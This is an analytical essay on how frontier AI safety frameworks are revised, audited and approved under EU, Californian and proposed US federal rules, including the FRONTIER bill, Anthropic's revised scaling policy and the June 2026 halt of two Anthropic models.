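| Weights released | Updated report first, since the filters no longer protect anyone | Depends on Larkfield's framework | New report, if the change makes an assessment necessary |

Under the rules in the California column, Larkfield might argue in November that the published weights are identical to those it was already using, so they can't be a "modified version" of anything. If its framework covered only changes to the weights, publishing them would need no new report, even though it would be the least reversible decision of the year.

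The FRONTIER bill has the opposite weakness. It mentions the release of weights but may not cover retraining that doubles a model's skill at cyberattacks. The passage on counting training compute refers to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", which suggests that the drafters meant to include training too. Larkfield could avoid the doubt by calling the April version a new model, but the bill doesn't define "new" either, so what it requires could depend on how a company labels an update.

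In August, Larkfield might not need to update its EU Model Report if the February report had already described the version without the classifier, explained who would get it and justified the risk. A Model Report covers versions that the developer is going to release as well as those already available. Under the FRONTIER bill, Larkfield could delay publishing its report if the security firms received the model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, but it would have to send the report to the government by the time the firms got access.

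Both American texts define deployment as giving a model to a third party. Larkfield could therefore retrain a model used only by its own staff without having to publish a transparency report.

The EU test is the best general rule of the three because it depends on whether the argument for safety still holds, wherever the change occurs. But the developer applies it first, and may be slow to conclude that its own argument has failed. A short list of changes that always require a new report would help. The list could include the bill's criteria on fine-tuning and weights, plus the removal of any safeguard that the last report relied on.

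### Changes to the framework

A change to the framework can affect every model at once. In California, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The FRONTIER bill has the same yearly review and 30-day deadline. California doesn't define "material", but the bill defines a material modification as a significant change, including a change in how the developer assesses or manages catastrophic risk.

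Samwald and colleagues require a fuller review every 12 months, or earlier if the developer has reasonable grounds to think that it isn't following its framework or that the framework is becoming inadequate. The developer must consider whether the framework suits its present models and those it expects over the next 12 months. It must also record each failure to follow the framework and the reasons. Every update needs a version number and a changelog, and the developer must send it to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally.

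All of these rules still allow a developer to weaken its framework. Suppose Larkfield's cyber threshold is eight hours, and on 5 October a new model reaches nine. On 6 October Larkfield raises the threshold to 12 hours, and on 7 October it releases the model. California gives it until 5 November to publish the new framework and its reasons. Readers of the transparency report might notice the change on the day of release, but by then it would be too late to object. By contrast, a bank that amends its base prospectus must first get the authority's approval for the supplement. Even without requiring approval, the law could require developers to publish their justification 30 days before they rely on a weaker rule.

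### Anthropic's third Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic made a far larger change on 24 February 2026, when it stopped tying each capability threshold to required safeguards. It also dropped its commitment to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. According to GovAI, that commitment dated from the policy's first version.

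Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, if AI could automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic thinks every developer should make a strong argument that even a state-backed team could not use the model or its stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. Its own plans for that level of capability include ambitious security research and a log of all critical development work. Anthropic declines to commit to the industry standard on its own, but it makes some commitments that apply when it is confident that competitors are doing the same.

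The policy also introduced Anthropic's Risk Reports, which are due every three to six months and must cover any internal models that pose significant extra risk.

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, taken together. If a careful company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

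Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself to commitments it couldn't later change.

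His point about the old wording also makes the timing harder to defend. If the policy already allowed for reckless competitors, Anthropic could have kept its commitment until they appeared. Karnofsky's other reason, according to Zvi, is that he thinks specific commitments were a mistake in the first place and prefers goals that the company aspires to meet.

Many critics objected less to the wording than to what Anthropic had led people to believe. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees called the policy an explicit commitment and invited the commenter to hold the company to it. The commenter exempts Karnofsky, whose position seemed consistent over time. Another disagrees, noting that Karnofsky had written a report in favour of if-then commitments. In a comment quoted in the discussion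 of Zvi's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

Karnofsky and the critics can both be right, because Anthropic kept the power to revise the document while some of its staff apparently described it as a firm promise. The argument about competition may justify the new policy, but it doesn't resolve the objection of people who supported or joined the company because of the old one. Outsiders also can't be sure how much to rely on the next commitment, including the duty to publish Risk Reports.

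California's 30-day rule may not have applied to this rewrite, because Anthropic meets its duties under Senate Bill 53 through a separate compliance framework. A company's best-known promises can therefore be in a different document from its legally binding ones. Anthropic published its reasons for the rewrite the same day anyway.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, the fourth revision in 134 days. Some differences from version 3.0 are cosmetic. For example, the threshold called "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" is now called "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", but its definition is the same.

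The threshold for automated AI research changed in substance between versions 3.0 and 3.4. In version 3.0, a model reached it if it could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In version 3.4, the threshold is reached if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at double the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI and automation is a plausible cause. If training compute and better algorithms together normally make effective compute grow ninefold in a year, doubled progress would make it grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

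It isn't obvious whether this made the threshold easier or harder to reach. Replacing the research staff is a new way to reach it, but the baseline for doubled progress may be higher than before if AI advanced faster after 2024. An authority that had approved version 3.0 for a year would have needed to work this out within five months. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for the smaller revisions, which would help, but it lists none for version 3.0, presumably because so much of the text was new.

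### How medical device makers clear changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical devices in advance. Makers of many devices need its permission to sell a device and to make any later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for software that improves with new data. In December 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with their application for the device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without another application.

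The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices divides the plan into three parts. A manufacturer might have a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans from one brand of scanner, and expect to add a second brand next year.

1. In the description of modifications, the manufacturer specifies the planned change, which is to retrain the program on images from the second scanner.
2. In the modification protocol, it explains how it will collect the images, retrain and test the program, and release the update. It also sets pass marks, perhaps that the new version must still detect at least 92 per cent of strokes.
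3. In the impact assessment, it weighs the benefits and risks of the change and shows how the protocol controls those risks. The program might get worse at reading images from the first scanner, for example, so the tests have to include both.

If the new version detects only 90 per cent, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The manufacturer also can't use the plan to make the device look for tumours, because that would be a new use.

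The description would transfer well to release decisions that a frontier developer controls. In February, Larkfield could specify that it will remove the cyber classifier for up to 40 security firms, which checks the firms must pass, and what it will log. An official who read this would know fairly precisely what would happen in August. Larkfield could describe the method and aim of its April post-training, but not all the abilities that would result.

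The modification protocol may be the most useful part for AI, because it can deal with some results that nobody can predict. Larkfield could commit to running a fixed set of tests after each round of training, with a stated level of elicitation effort, and to releasing the new version under the plan only if every score stays below a set mark. Otherwise, the new version would go back to the authority. The protocol would still miss a danger that none of the tests covered.

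The impact assessment depends most on changes being predictable. The stroke program does one task, and doctors can check its answers against what happened to the patients. A frontier model has millions of users with different aims, so Larkfield can't list the effects of a new base model before training it. It might be able to assess the August change reasonably well, because the customers are known and the model already exists. The FDA also expects manufacturers to consider how several changes interact, which would be worth copying. Allowing fine-tuning and removing the classifier might each be tolerable alone, but a security firm with both could train away the model's refusals and get answers that no classifier had screened.

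Some changes don't suit such a plan even when the developer can describe them perfectly. If the stroke program fails after an update, the manufacturer can restore the old version and warn hospitals. Larkfield can also restore a classifier or close its fine-tuning service, but it can't take back published weights. A sensible plan for frontier models would cover limited changes that the developer can reverse, and leave new base models and weight releases to a separate decision.

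## How regulators review and approve frameworks

A plan like that needs an authority with the power to approve it. The two frontier AI laws in force in December 2026, the EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53, give nobody the power to approve a developer's framework. The New York and Illinois laws won't either when their duties begin. Under all four laws, Larkfield can start relying on its framework the day it finishes it.

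### What each law does with a framework

The EU comes closest to an official review. A developer that signs the code of practice sends its full framework to the AI Office, which can ask questions or conclude that the framework does not meet the code.

Signing the code has a limited legal effect. Under the AI Act, a provider can rely on the code to demonstrate that it meets its duties. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate in August 2025, but they did not assess the frameworks that individual companies later wrote to meet it. Signing therefore won't protect Larkfield if it writes a poor framework.

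California's officials mostly act after a developer publishes its framework. The state can seek a penalty if the framework omits a required subject or the developer breaks its promises, but no official has to judge whether the promises are good enough. If Larkfield set its cyber threshold at 400 hours of expert work instead of eight, almost no model would reach it, but it would be hard to say which part of the law Larkfield had broken.

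New York requires more detail but leaves that gap open. Illinois goes further. Tam's *United States* points out that the state requires annual independent compliance audits from 2028. An auditor could report that Larkfield skipped a test it had promised, but would still pass the 400-hour threshold if Larkfield kept to it.

Two other California bills concern outside certifiers and auditors. In its original 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given developers that chose to be certified some protection in court. AB 1405, from the same year, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. Neither original text required developers to get a framework approved before releasing a model, though legislators may have changed both bills considerably since.

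CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This may explain why the laws don't require officials to approve frameworks, since companies didn't usually ask an official to clear them first.

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Furthest step towards approval | Who checks compliance | Who judges adequacy |
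|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | In use | Filing, with minimum content | AI Office | AI Office, against the code |
| California SB 53 | In force | Publication, with required subjects | State officials, after publication | No official |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Publication, with required subjects in detail | State officials, after publication | No official |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework duty and audits from 2028 | Compliance audit | Independent auditor | No official |
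| FRONTIER bill | Not law | Compliance audit and adequacy assessment | Independent auditor | Licensed private verifier, for the largest developers |
| ARI blueprint | Advocacy proposal | Government examination against binding standards | Government, later with private verifiers | Government only |

### Why ARI keeps adequacy review in government hands

In its August 2026 blueprint, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) separates compliance review, which checks whether a developer follows its framework, from adequacy review, in which an examiner checks the framework against the federal minimum standards in force at the time. Larkfield could pass compliance review but fail adequacy review by keeping to its 400-hour threshold. It could do the reverse by adopting a sensible eight-hour threshold and never running the test.

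The regulator would set minimum standards and revise them on a fixed cycle, drawing on developers' commitments, its own technical analysis, independent research and the findings of earlier examinations. If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard was feasible, the regulator could require it of all developers in the next cycle. Congress would list the risk domains in the statute, and the regulator could add domains but not remove them.

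ARI models the inspection of companies on the Federal Reserve, which keeps permanent teams supervising the largest American banks. Private firms would take on some of the work in three phases:

1. The government conducts every examination, because ARI sees no healthy market of independent verification organizations today.
2. In each risk domain, the government and one accredited verifier, chosen by the developer, both examine the developer.
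3. The developer chooses one accredited verifier for each domain and the government assigns another. The government still conducts a share of all examinations.

Each domain moves to the next phase separately, once an official certifies that it has enough accredited verifiers. A private verifier could therefore examine Larkfield's cyber safeguards while the government alone examined its biological ones. If the market for private verifiers never develops, the government continues to examine safeguards itself. ARI expects the government to have too few staff for the volume of work before it lacks the competence to do it.

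The phases cover only compliance. ARI argues that a competent outsider can examine compliance, because the work consists of measuring conduct against a fixed, published text. Judging adequacy helps to decide what the next standards should require, so ARI treats it as public policy and would never delegate it. This seems right, because whoever decides that an eight-hour threshold is strict enough is deciding how much danger other people must live with, and a firm paid by Larkfield has no obvious right to decide that.

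The boundary between checking compliance and judging adequacy is less clear in practice. If Larkfield promises "best-effort" filtering, a compliance examiner can't tell whether it kept the promise without deciding how good the filter should be. Private verifiers checking compliance would then also be judging adequacy. Precise minimum standards would leave them less room to do so.

If a developer and the regulator disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI would halt further development or deployment until they settle the dispute. This would give the regulator something close to a power of approval. But a developer could begin work under a framework that no official had cleared, and a good examination result wouldn't entitle it to make later releases without interference.

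### How the FRONTIER bill divides the work

The FRONTIER bill would have private firms assess whether frameworks are adequate. It grew out of a June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's frontier provisions closely tracked the three state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so much state law.

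H.R. 9925 went to committees of the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July and has not become law. Before introducing the bill, its sponsors narrowed the clause limiting state laws, but the clause would still stop states from imposing their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets, so the Illinois audits might never begin if the bill passes.

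A developer's duties grow with its size, which the bill measures over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Model reports and incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Framework, registration, yearly compliance audit |
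| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing adequacy assessment by a licensed verifier |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days from enactment to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and would review them every year. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks within a year of enactment. If the Under Secretary set the requirements on the last permitted day, developers would have about six months to write a framework that met them.

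The legal force of this rule is less clear than it should be. The Office of Rep. Trahan says frameworks must conform to the minimum requirements. But the section of the July text that creates the duty to publish lists its nine subjects without mentioning the rule, and the penalty of up to $1 million a day is for violations of that section. A developer accused of missing a requirement that appears only in the rule would probably raise this in court, though the sponsors could fix the problem by adding one sentence.

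Large developers must also register, and may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, and the Under Secretary doesn't have to assess the framework before accepting the statement.

The developer hires an independent third party with expertise in frontier safety to audit its compliance each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to staff, systems and unredacted documents, although the developer may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer has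 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The adequacy assessment is more demanding. A very large developer must retain a verifier licensed by the Under Secretary, and the verifier must report at least every six months. The verifier assesses the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards, including safeguards for models used only by staff. Suppose Larkfield has grown into this tier and receives a critical report on 1 March, at the same time as the Under Secretary. Larkfield must tell the verifier by 15 March what it will do about the problems. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough, and Larkfield must pass this opinion to the Under Secretary by 31 March.

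If the verifier thinks Larkfield's plan is inadequate, the bill gives the verifier little power to require changes. The verification section penalizes failures such as refusing access or not responding, but not leaving a weakness in place. The Under Secretary may be able to make some corrective action mandatory by rule. Otherwise, the clearest route to a binding order is available only when the danger becomes an imminent catastrophic risk. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, concludes that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. Even Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that championed this model of verification and welcomed the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier.

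The government's strongest influence over adequacy would come from licensing. A prospective verifier must submit a plan with the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and the Under Secretary can license the verifier only after finding every element of the plan adequate. The Under Secretary therefore approves the verifier's methods, and the verifier applies them to Larkfield's framework. The Under Secretary can revoke the licence if the methods become obsolete, the verifier loses its independence, or models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards that it failed to flag.

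Fathom thinks competition between verifiers will keep their methods up to date, and that the threat of losing a licence will keep them honest. But catastrophes are rare, so feedback comes slowly. A verifier that approves safeguards that leave a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year has about a 90 per cent chance of a clean record after ten years (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904). The bill partly addresses this by letting the Under Secretary order extra assessments to reproduce a verifier's findings. Officials may learn more from these repeat checks than from the record of disasters.

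ARI and the sponsors also disagree about liability. The bill protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, unless the plaintiff proves by clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. ARI would allow limited protection while the market is young and the government is examining the same domain, but would reduce it once the public depends on the private examinations. Early protection makes some sense, because a verifier that could lose everything over one mistake might refuse the work. Permanent protection is harder to justify for a firm that judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

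### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

These verifiers apply the standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill, safeguards meet this standard when the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. One natural way to apply the test is to multiply the probability of each benefit or harm by its size.

Suppose Larkfield's October model will bring $20 billion of benefits over the next year and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion (0.01 × $500 billion), so the model passes the test comfortably. Now suppose a better filter would cost $100 million and halve the chance of that harm. The filter would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm, 25 times its cost, but the test doesn't require it because the benefits already outweigh the expected harm.

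A rule that applied to each safeguard separately would require the developer to adopt any measure that prevents more expected harm than it costs, including the filter. The bill's test becomes more lenient as a model becomes more useful, and the most useful models are often the most capable and dangerous.

The result also depends on numbers that nobody can measure well. If the chance of disaster is 5 per cent instead of 1, the expected harm is $25 billion and the same model fails. Experts could easily disagree by that much. Larkfield would supply much of the evidence on benefits, and it has a reason to be optimistic about them. The bill also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. Customers and shareholders receive most of the benefits, while the victims of a cyberattack may receive none.

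A test that demanded zero risk would rule out every general-purpose model, including those that find software flaws and may prevent more attacks than they enable. Regulators also weigh the benefits of medicines against their dangers, but the patient who takes on a medicine's risk usually gets its benefit, whereas an AI model can endanger people who don't benefit from it. The Under Secretary could improve the test through the minimum requirements for assessments. These could make verifiers consider each feasible safeguard, give a range for their estimates and show whether the verdict changes within that range.

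### The November 2026 outlines

Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November. In her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, she said the full text would follow. Its wording will matter most on the status of the minimum requirements and on what happens when a developer ignores a verifier, where the July text is weakest.

Three other members of the House announced a second bill on the same day. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency, with civil penalties for violations. Jacobs calls the bill a floor that states could build on, which is its clearest difference from FRONTIER. The sponsors have published an outline and are still seeking comments on the legislative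 text.

Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, wants companies to show that they have "done their homework" before wide use, with outsiders checking their work. Her statement leaves unclear whether those outsiders would check compliance, adequacy or both. It is as consistent with an annual audit as with a law under which an official approves each framework.

In September ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by the government instead of the companies. Jacobs seems to agree about the problem, since she criticises the fact that companies now "write their own rules". Requiring companies to publish a framework would not solve it unless someone other than the companies also set minimum standards.

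### What the developers propose

OpenAI's federal blueprint would use outside assessors, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that this assumes a private assessment industry that doesn't yet exist. It suggests that, with roughly five frontier laboratories, a government-run service could be faster to set up and more independent. It also argues that the rest of OpenAI's scheme would depend on liability for severe harm, which the blueprint includes as a principle but doesn't develop into a usable standard.

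Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early private draft of a bill by Anthropic that would require large developers to test for serious risks and publish safety plans. According to the law firm, developers would not need anyone's approval before using a safety plan. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and its models. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

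Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an outline on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he wants mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, evaluators with "employee-like access", and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing. If the government sets these thresholds, developers would lose much of their freedom to set their own.

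Google has also published a blueprint, according to ARI. Common Dreams considers Amodei's outline more detailed and more explicit about limits than the proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

All these companies have an interest in which rules are adopted. Rules based on outside review of a company's own framework suit developers that already have a long framework and the staff to maintain it. Federal rules that replace state ones also save them money. These interests are a reason to look closely at who would choose and pay the reviewers, but they don't make the proposals wrong, and Amodei's thresholds would presumably restrict Anthropic as well.

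### Should an authority approve frameworks?

The most obvious argument for approving frameworks is speed. If Larkfield makes six releases a year and an official review of each takes a month, its models spend a total of six months a year waiting for review. If regulators approved its framework instead, it would wait only once. But approval saves time only if it replaces checks that the government would otherwise make. None of the four laws described above makes developers wait for a decision on each release, so adding framework approval to them would slow developers down.

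Approving frameworks could also save examiners' time, though perhaps less than supporters hope. Suppose five developers each make six releases a year, and a full review of each release takes one team 20 working days. Reviewing every release would take 600 team-days a year, or about three teams working 220 days each. If a thorough framework review takes 60 days, reviewing all five frameworks would take 300 team-days, or between one and two teams. The saving would matter much more with 50 developers. Even then, someone has to check that developers follow the approved frameworks.

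Predictability may be the better argument for approval in advance. A company about to spend a billion dollars on training would like to know which safeguards the finished model will need. If an official has accepted Larkfield's cyber threshold and the accompanying filters, Larkfield can build the filters while the model trains. It also has less reason to fear that a new official will raise unexpected objections. ARI makes a similar argument for clear published standards in place of ad hoc intervention, but doesn't propose approval in advance.

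The main danger is that people will mistake approval of the framework for a finding that the models are safe. A bank's customers may understand that a bad bond can have an approved prospectus, but hospital managers choosing an AI system may not realise that an unsafe model can have an approved framework, and Larkfield's salespeople are unlikely to volunteer this. The law could require a plain notice of what the official checked, like the one in American prospectuses. It could also adopt ARI's rule that no examination result gives a developer immunity or a presumption in its favour in court, since approval could otherwise leave victims worse off than they are now.

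Regulatory capture, in which an authority comes to serve the companies it oversees, is a risk in any scheme with five rich developers and a small pool of experts. Examiners may hope to work for the companies later, and private verifiers also need their contracts renewed. ARI proposes that developers' fees go through a fund run by the regulator. It would also limit how much of a verifier's revenue could come from one developer, rotate examiners, and restrict job moves between examiners and developers. If two examiners reached markedly different conclusions about the same developer, the regulator would investigate.

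Even with these measures, approving Larkfield's framework gives an official a personal reason to believe that it was good. Admitting in October that the January approval was a mistake would be embarrassing and easy to put off. To counter this, a separate team could handle investigations, and the authority could publish its reasons for each approval so that outsiders could point out a mistake before the official does.

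Standards also go out of date, and so do frameworks, as Anthropic's frequent revisions show. ARI proposes a regular review cycle with a ratchet, meaning that the technical requirements may change but the public's margin of safety must never shrink. The ratchet prevents a quiet weakening of the rules, but regulators may find it hard to drop a useless test, because a company or campaigner can always claim that the replacement is weaker. The whole scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

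Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, objects to fixing detailed rules because, he argues, the technology changes faster than any law. This is a better argument against writing tests into a statute than against approving frameworks, because an approval can expire after six months or when the developer reaches a capability that the framework did not anticipate. But shorter approvals offer less predictability, and a six-month approval gives little assurance to a company that spends nine months training a model.

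The value of approval therefore depends largely on what it would replace. In California, where no official now judges whether a framework is adequate, even an imperfect approval would add a check on the 400-hour threshold. If Congress instead used approval as a reason to stop examining models or to block lawsuits, it would give up evidence about a model that emerges after its framework is approved and rely on the earlier opinion of the framework.

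### What a pre-approval law would have to add

Some members of Congress have proposed giving the federal government power to approve AI models or companies, rather than frameworks. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a bill that would keep an advanced system off the market until it met safety criteria under a programme run by the Department of Energy. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a proposal, modelled on the supervision of national banks, that would require an AI company to hold a charter and renew it every ten years. The charter would cover the company in general, much as a framework does, but high-risk systems would still need separate federal approval.

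FRONTIER would be an easier starting point, because it already forbids large developers to operate without a current disclosure statement. Congress could require that statement to include a framework approved by the Under Secretary. It would then have to settle several matters that the July text leaves out:

1. The official needs a duty to approve or refuse, with written reasons and a deadline. The law should also say that silence is not approval, as European securities law does.
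2. The minimum requirements must say how strict a framework has to be. If they only list subjects, an official would have to approve the 400-hour threshold.
3. The law must let a conforming release go ahead without further permission. Without that sentence, the developer gets an extra hurdle and no predictability in return.
4. The law must list what the approval excludes, starting with new base models, published weights and dangers outside the framework.
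5. The approval needs an expiry date, a way for the official to withdraw it early, and a rule for models that customers are already using.

Deciding whether each release conforms to the framework may be the hardest part of the scheme to design. Larkfield could decide alone, but then the approval would depend on how it reads its own test results. Having an official decide every time would bring back release-by-release approval. The law could require a named officer at Larkfield to sign a declaration of conformity and file it with the model report, under penalty for a false statement. A verifier could then examine a random sample of releases, plus every release that scored close to a threshold. Larkfield wouldn't know in advance which of its routine releases the verifier would pick.

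## How regulators review and block individual releases

Authorities can also act on individual releases, whether or not anyone has approved the developer's safety framework. In June 2026 the American government halted two Anthropic models for 18 days and asked OpenAI to limit a launch, although Congress had passed no law for reviewing frontier models. China checks generative AI services before the public can use them, and the EU can restrict a model that is already on sale.

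### Five ways to act on a release

Suppose Larkfield tells an authority on 1 October that it wants to launch its new model at the end of the month. Depending on the law, the authority could respond in five ways.

1. It can test the model. A technical agency usually does this once a model reaches a stated size or capability, and the work takes days or weeks. Testing alone doesn't delay the launch, so Larkfield has nothing to appeal, though it may want a way to dispute a wrong result.

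2. It can make Larkfield wait. The notice starts the clock, and Larkfield may launch when the period ends even if nobody has replied. American merger law works like this, with a usual wait of 30 days. An appeal matters mainly if officials can extend the period.

3. It can require permission. Larkfield applies and can't launch until an official agrees. The permission then lasts until it expires or the official withdraws it. Because silence blocks the launch, Larkfield needs a deadline for the decision as well as a right to appeal against a refusal.

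4. It can put a condition on access. An official who thinks the model is too dangerous for everyone might allow it for 200 vetted customers until the safeguards improve. Larkfield can challenge a formal condition in court, but if it simply agreed to a request, there may be no decision for a court to review.

5. It can order Larkfield to stop, before or after the launch. A minister, senior official or judge usually does this because of a danger or a breach of the law. Larkfield normally has to obey while it appeals, so the expiry date of the order and the speed of the court matter a great deal.

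### The June order and its 30-day window

The American review scheme could have been much stricter. On 21 May, according to The Next Web, President Trump rejected a draft that would have required a 90-day review before release. He worried that it could weaken America's lead in AI.

On 2 June the US president signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

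The 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, not the public release. If Larkfield planned to give its model to a group of banks on 1 October, the government could get access from 1 September, and the public launch might come weeks after the banks receive the model.

The order gives the government no power to refuse a release on day 31. It expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new models. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so Larkfield couldn't rely on it to sue over a designation it thought was wrong.

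Licensing had prominent supporters in 2023. In May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models. To keep a licence, a company would have had to manage risks, test its models before deployment and report incidents. Congress didn't adopt the proposal.

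The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three possible gaps in the voluntary scheme. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could cover too few models, and the review could be too short to find the risks. The order's focus on cyber capabilities already excludes some dangerous models, such as one that could help someone make a biological weapon but is poor at hacking. The research service also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of these models could attract attackers.

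### The halt to Fable and Mythos

Ten days after Trump signed the order, and before the agencies had designed the voluntary scheme, the Commerce Department used export-control law, which lets it restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technology to foreigners. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that on 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models because of national security risks. Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had just launched.

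The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first major case in which the United States applied export controls directly to AI models instead of hardware such as chips. News came on 26 June that Mythos 5 could return to certain trusted American organisations from 28 June. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day.

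Anthropic would have had trouble appealing, and negotiation was probably faster. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's decisions from the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies, so a company has only narrower arguments, such as a constitutional claim.

The government also obtained promises that went beyond the two models. Mint's *We'll begin restoring access tomorrow* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) had asked whether the government might use its early reviews to impose soft mandates or extract concessions from developers. The Anthropic case involved a binding order rather than a voluntary review, but it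 showed other developers what might happen if they didn't cooperate.

The halt also had a downside for security. Mythos 5 was meant for cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, who for at least 16 days could not use it to find weaknesses in their own systems. The order may still have been right if the models made it easy for criminals to carry out a serious attack. Outsiders can't judge this without seeing the government's evidence.

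OpenAI's case was less formal. At the government's request, it delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. Altman accepted that extensive testing was reasonable but objected, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." His objection may still be consistent with his 2023 support for a licensing agency, since an agency would presumably have published rules and made decisions that OpenAI could contest, which an informal request doesn't provide.

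### An unpublished scheme and a quieter testing centre

The agencies finished the voluntary scheme by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the scheme's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Officials planned to discuss it with industry partners on 4 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the scheme.

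By then a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for publication. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview the big companies received. If Larkfield has read the rules, it can prepare for the tests while its model is still training. A smaller rival might learn of a threshold only when an official phones to say its model has crossed it.

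Some secrecy makes sense. Developers could train on published test questions, and a list of the hacking skills that most worry the NSA would interest attackers. But the government could publish the timetable, the officials responsible, the conditions for becoming a trusted partner and a procedure for disputes without helping attackers.

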